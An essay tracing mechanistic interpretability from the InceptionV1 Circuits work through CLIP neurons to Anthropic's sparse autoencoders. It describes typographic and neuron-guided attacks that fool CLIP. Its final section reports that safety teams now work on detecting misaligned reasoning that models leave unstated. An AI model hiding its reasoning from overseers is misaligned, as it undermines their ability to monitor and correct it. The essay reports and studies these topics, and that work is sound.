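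"Zoom In" left testing this account by editing the weights to a later article. Olah's slides report one such edit, in which the network misclassified animals facing right after the right-facing head-and-neck detector was removed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that such an experiment can show that a component matters without showing what it does, because several accounts of its role may predict the same damage. The dog-head result is more informative than a general loss of accuracy, since the account predicts which animals the network should get wrong. It would be strong evidence only if the network also still classified left-facing animals about as well as before.

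High-low frequency detectors are the best evidence against the worry that researchers would only find features they already had in mind. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, as where a hummingbird's head feathers meet an out-of-focus background. Olah told Wiblin that he had never heard anyone predict them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen in mixed3a, each with its own preferred orientation. They also fire when the texture changes within a single object, such as between the brushed metal of a music player and its shiny screen, so they aren't simply boundary detectors.

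The team thought of at least two ways the network could build its high-low frequency detectors. The detectors could inherit their preferred orientation from earlier neurons, or the network could create it by arranging general detectors of fine and coarse texture in space. The weights supported the second explanation. The strongest inputs to each high-low frequency detector fell into two groups, one for fine texture and one for coarse, and all the detectors used the same two groups. For example, one group excites a detector on the left and inhibits it on the right, while the other does the reverse.

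To check that the groups were real, the researchers used matrix factorization to summarize the weights as two mixtures of earlier neurons. When tested on drawn patterns, each mixture responded to fineness or coarseness and mostly ignored orientation. InceptionV1 has a narrowing step between these layers that may have made the split unusually clean, but they found similar mixtures in networks without one. A few neurons did not fit the groups. For example, neuron 181 in conv2d2 already responds to a contrast of textures, but it contributes as if it simply detected fine texture.

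In the next layer, these detectors mainly help to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from them, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. Many of these later neurons respond in the same way whichever side is blurred, which makes sense if they only need to detect where one thing ends and another begins.

### How much of the network the team understood

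In the introduction to the Circuits thread on Distill, the organizers considered the network's 10,000 neurons few enough for a group to go through one at a time. In his 2020 slides, Olah counted about 3,000 of them as understood "quite well," spread unevenly across the layers. He put coverage at around 80% in the early layers. The first five layers make up this group and have 1,056 neurons, so the team understood about 840 there. That leaves roughly 2,160 understood neurons among the other 9,000 or so, or about one in four. Olah also wrote on the slides that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed fully understanding one as a challenge for the field.

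The phrase "quite well" covers very different amounts of work. The team expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons and spent months. When it sorted the first five layers into families, it admitted that it had given many neurons only a few minutes' attention and had grouped them partly for convenience. The team argued that the basics of a neuron are usually visible at a glance, as they had been with the curve detectors, where months of extra work confirmed the first impression. But the curve detectors are only one family, and the team chose them partly because they were easy to test, so they are weak evidence about the other families.

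### Small claims as a standard of evidence

Olah and his co-authors defended this way of working by comparing interpretability to a young natural science. Drawing on the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, they described a field in which researchers did not agree on what to study or how to judge results. Some wanted a benchmark to score the effectiveness of interpretability methods, and others wanted to evaluate methods through user studies. Olah and his co-authors preferred to study the network as a biologist studies an organism, making claims about it and checking whether they are true. They thought small circuits suited this approach because claims about the behaviour of a small enough circuit become questions of mathematics.

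They also defended results that don't come as a single number. In the interview with Wiblin, Olah gave the example of Anscombe's quartet, four data sets that share the same summary statistics but look completely different when plotted. He also pointed out that the discovery of cells was an important qualitative result.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also wanted falsifiable claims and thought the field was making too few of them. A striking image can make people feel they understand something whether or not it is faithful to the network. People who inspect images by eye may choose the ones that suit them, or see what they expected to see. In their view, studies of single neurons also tend to assume that the neuron has a clearly separate job and is typical of the network. They listed Olah's articles from 2017, 2018 and 2020 among those whose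 claims rest only on visualizations or qualitative properties.

This criticism is unfair to the work on curve detectors. The team measured responses to drawn shapes, labelled images without seeing the activations, and rebuilt the circuit from its explanation. The criticism fits the other few thousand neurons much better, since nobody had tested most of them this way. The team did make it easier to check for selective examples. Its catalogue of the first five layers lets a reader open any neuron and see the 50 neurons it connects to most strongly in the previous layer, and the 50 in the next. But the reader still has to judge from images what those neurons detect.

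That is a problem for every reading of the weights, because a weight makes sense only if the neurons at both ends are labeled correctly. When an audience member raised this at a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah answered that the pictures are only variable names. He said a car detector is really defined by its weights from the wheel, window and car body detectors, and anyone who doubts the wheel detector can examine its weights in turn, all the way back to the pixels. He added that this is a lot of work. The team had done much of it for curves, but the chain from the pixels to a car or a dog head is far longer, and each link needs a correct label.

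Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies ignoring all the connections outside the car circuit. To find out how many connections a neuron needs, they deleted some from several image networks, including Inception, without retraining the rest. They then compared the neuron's activations on 2,000 photographs before and after the deletions. One neuron in AlexNet had 12,864 grids of weights leading to it, and its activations stayed highly correlated with the originals when only 13 remained. Other neurons deteriorated quickly as more connections were deleted.

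A diagram with a handful of connections can therefore be nearly complete, but only a test like this can show whether it is. Hamblin and colleagues also found that gradient-based measures were a better guide than weight size to which connections to keep. A large weight early in the network may affect the neuron only through a tiny weight in a later layer. This matters more for longer circuits, such as the one for dog heads, than for the diagrams of two adjacent layers that Olah's team usually drew. A small circuit that preserves a neuron's activations may still consist of parts that nobody can interpret.

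The objection Olah took most seriously was the amount of effort involved. In 2021 he told Wiblin that the largest circuit his team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He hoped that symmetries like the one in the curve circuit would make up part of the difference, and that stronger models would have cleaner features. He thought it would not be crazy to have a thousand people audit a model if the stakes were high enough. He was less keen on having AI systems do the work, partly because he liked the idea of humans understanding things and partly because he thought the proposals for it were immature.

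More people would not have solved the problem of polysemantic neurons, however. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Even in the early layers of InceptionV1, the team could not interpret some neurons. Gorton (2024) later re-examined those layers, including their curve detectors, using sparse autoencoders.

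## Evidence from other networks, and the ideas carried over to Anthropic

The months of work on curve detectors would be much more useful if other networks had them too. Olah and colleagues offered anecdotal evidence that they do, showing curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 side by side. They thought that if such matches were common, researchers might fill in a "periodic table of visual features" across models. But all four networks are image classifiers, and neurons whose visualizations look similar may still compute different things.

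Olah and colleagues also proposed a harder test of universality. They wrote that if a feature first seen in an artificial network later turned up in a brain, it would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Neuroscientists already believed that brains contain curve detectors, so finding them in artificial networks did not give them a new prediction to test. High-low frequency detectors were a better candidate because nobody on the team had expected them, and some neuroscientists thought animals might have them too.

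### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported neurons of roughly this kind in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. They then trained convolutional networks overnight to predict each neuron's response. After a correction for noise, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71.

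The researchers then used these models much as Olah's team had used InceptionV1. For each neuron they generated the image that should excite it most, plus 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the best image's predicted response. The next day they showed such images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

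For many neurons, one part of the varied images stayed the same while another changed. These neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but responded to any piece of a certain texture in the other. Images that combined a fixed pattern with a changeable texture in this way produced 86% of the response to the varied images, while images that treated the whole field as one texture produced 31%. In about three quarters of neurons, the changeable part responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did. The team also gave the models pictures in which striped patterns filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds. Nearly all the model neurons responded most strongly to pictures with a boundary, and for most neurons, the stripes in those pictures were finer on one side than the other.

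Ding and colleagues themselves compare the mouse neurons to high-low frequency detectors. Their study is the best evidence that a feature found in image classifiers also exists in an animal, but the match is approximate. The mouse neurons stand out because one part of their receptive field tolerates shifts, and the two parts only tend to differ in how fine a pattern they prefer. The researchers ran the boundary tests on the models, not on mice, and those models are convolutional networks too. The hypothesis was also not new to everyone involved, since "Zoom In" thanks Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, for discussing links between circuits and neuroscience. The researchers traced connections between some mouse neurons but did not examine whether mice build these detectors from fine-texture and coarse-texture detectors, as InceptionV1 does.

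### CLIP and its multimodal neurons

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, gave the team a very different network to study. It learned from images and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. One half of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and the other half does the same for text. Training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify a photograph, a program puts each candidate label into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

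*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the image half of CLIP. Gabriel Goh led the research and discovered the multimodal neurons. Olah mentored the team, worked on the framing and wrote the part about neurons for geographical regions. Goh and Michael Petrov together found the best-known example, a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a spider, a picture of the word "spider", and the comic-book character in costume or as a drawing. Nick Cammarata noticed that the neurons resembled some that doctors had recorded in epilepsy patients, including one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

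Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read, which suggested a way to fool it. According to OpenAI's announcement of the research, neuron 1330 responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". When the researchers added that string to a picture of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels in real photographs often worked too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper. Like the baseball that caused a grey whale to be classified as a shark, these attacks are evidence that the team had understood something about the network, because the neurons' responses suggested which mistakes it would make.

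Some of the neurons had learned offensive associations. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America, and a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. It hoped that inspecting neurons would help developers find such problems before release. But inspection only reveals associations that show up in single neurons, and the team had already found knowledge that didn't show up that way. CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, yet the researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron. Attribution didn't break the city down into parts such as "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the information was stored in a direction or in some more complicated structure.

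Still, OpenAI described most neurons in the model as readily interpretable. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) cast doubt on this in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They measured what each neuron contributes to CLIP's output through later layers, then searched for a small set of words or descriptions that add up to the same contribution. For neuron 2914, the words included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the descriptions included a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff.

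They used these mixtures to design misleading pictures. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they picked the neurons that matter most for telling the two apart, looked up which unrelated things those neurons also encode, and had an image generator draw dogs among those things. About 23% of the pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3% when they picked neurons at random. For four other pairs of labels, the success rate was only 5% to 8%.

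The two studies do not contradict each other outright. OpenAI's team studied RN50x4, a convolutional version of CLIP, while most of the 2024 results come from ViT-B-32, a transformer. The studies also used different standards. OpenAI's team counted a neuron as "readily interpretable" even if it responded to several things, as long as they shared a theme. By that standard, someone could call neuron 2914 a luxury neuron if it did not also respond to the Bullmastiff.

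### Why a network would mix cats with cars

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and cars, which have no common theme, so its weights are hard to interpret. Suppose the neuron excites a truck detector in the next layer. The network may have learned that weight because of cars, but then cat faces also excite the truck detector, and other weights have to cancel the effect. If the later neuron also responds to several unrelated features, the single weight connects each feature of the first neuron to each feature of the second.

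The car circuit gave Olah and colleagues a clue to why some neurons respond to unrelated things. Layer mixed4c has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Since the clean detector shows that the network can tell cars from dogs, they concluded that it combines the two features in the same neurons, which they called superposition, to save neurons.

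A small invented example shows how it can work. Three neurons, n1, n2 and n3, detect beagles, collies and poodles. A beagle gives the activations (1, 0, 0), and the network stores "car" as (1, 1, 1), without a neuron of its own. The next layer can recover both features with ordinary weights:

beagle = max(0, n1 − n2 − n3)

car = max(0, n1 + n2 + n3 − 1)

| What is at this position | n1, n2, n3 | Beagle reading | Car reading |
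|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Beagle and car | 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |

Three neurons now carry four features, and the readings are right as long as only one feature is present. When a beagle and a car appear at the same position, the readings no longer show the beagle. If that happens rarely enough, the network does better accepting the occasional mistake than using a fourth neuron. The benefit grows quickly with the size of the layer, because n neurons have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n.

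### What passed to Anthropic

Nine months after the article on CLIP's neurons appeared in Distill, Olah's new team published its first long paper on language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The team said it aimed to do for language models something similar to what the Circuits thread had tried to do for InceptionV1. Olah led the project and drafted the article. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, contain layers of neurons and also attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another. The researchers studied very small transformers with attention heads but no neuron layers, and multiplied out the weights to see what each path through the network does.

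The main discovery was the induction head. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Harry" and makes "Potter" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each word to the position of the next. The researchers also found induction heads built from the same two parts in large models, and others reproduced the general results. This comes closer to the standard "Zoom In" set for universality than anything in the original thread, because both the feature and the connections behind it recur. Gandelsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study of vision models and a 2024 study of GPT-2 as evidence that similar individual neurons form in different networks.

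When they moved to language models, the researchers therefore kept reading the weights and looking for the same patterns in different networks, but they stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit. Transformer layers pass information through a shared running total called the residual stream. Rotating its axes, and the weights to match, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates have no special meaning. The neuron layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues had little success in understanding them and suspected that superposition was the reason.

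Anthropic's researchers pursued this suspicion in 2022 with "Toy Models of Superposition", which showed that very small networks do store features this way. In 2023 they used sparse autoencoders to extract interpretable directions from a language model, and in 2024 they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Two papers from March 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's successor to the Distill series, traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes in answering a prompt, using attribution graphs that show which features contributed to which others. Each graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas a curve circuit's weights are the same for every photograph. This focus on individual inputs returns to an idea from "The Building Blocks of Interpretability".

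The idea that features are directions, which "Zoom In" had mostly illustrated with single neurons, became central to Anthropic's interpretability research. In the July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Olah restated the 2021 framework in terms of features. The main evidence in 2017 was generated images. For language models, researchers instead look at the passages that activate a feature and at what happens when they change its strength.

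### Sparse autoencoders return to InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton took the new method back to the network where the problem had first appeared. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

where b is a constant, each d_i is a learned direction, and f_i(x) is the strength of that direction for the input. Training penalizes the error in the rewriting and also the total strength, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few directions. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with up to eight times as many directions as neurons.

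Gorton tested the new directions on drawn curves, as Cammarata's team had tested the neurons, and found curve detectors for several of the orientations that the ten neurons in mixed3b had missed. No single neuron corresponds to these new detectors. One neuron responds to two very different curve orientations, and the autoencoder found a separate direction for each, although a third direction still responded to both. With a heavier penalty on total strength, that third direction grew weaker and the other two grew stronger.

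This fits superposition well, and drawn curves are a better test than a researcher's impression of some photographs. But Gorton called the work a very early report, and presented the examples as representative without trying to prove that they were. The split also depended on the penalty, which the researcher chooses. If one setting gives two curve detectors and another gives two plus a mixture, the autoencoder alone can't show which description matches the network's own units. Anthropic's researchers had met a related problem with language models. They had hoped that the error would start falling much more slowly once an autoencoder had enough directions, which would have suggested a true number of features, but they didn't see this happen.

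### Doubts about the units

More recent work on vision models has made the choice of unit less certain. In a study by Colin and colleagues, people had trouble with DINOv2's features, which suggests that a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee features people can understand.

Cammarata, who did much of the original work on curve detectors, now argues that the field was wrong to explain InceptionV1 through superposition. He presents this as a working hypothesis in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He thinks flaws in the network's design made its later layers overflow, and weak tools made those layers look even more disordered than they were. He attributes most of what had looked like arbitrary packing to a pattern he calls recursive generalization, which he finds much less worrying. The team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. Cammarata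 reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

If he is right, researchers can go back to studying neurons directly, without relying on a second network that introduces its own errors. The figure is striking, but it depends on what counts as easy to interpret, and OpenAI's similar description of CLIP's neurons shows how much that label can hide. Overflow in later layers also doesn't obviously explain Gorton's curve detectors, which are in an early layer. Blind predictions of how the neurons respond to new images, like Borowski and colleagues' tests on people, would be more convincing than another count of understood neurons.

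Meanwhile, the teams with the most resources have moved away from taking whole networks apart. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team historically focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, which is close to the aim of the Circuits thread. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include real incidents of such behaviour and concern that a model's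 written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

The team's newer tools still use some of the older ideas. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts that a language model represents partway through its layers. It averages derivatives over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer, so it still treats concepts as directions, but researchers don't have to identify neurons or trace circuits first. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) extended the lens in October in *Circuits Updates*.
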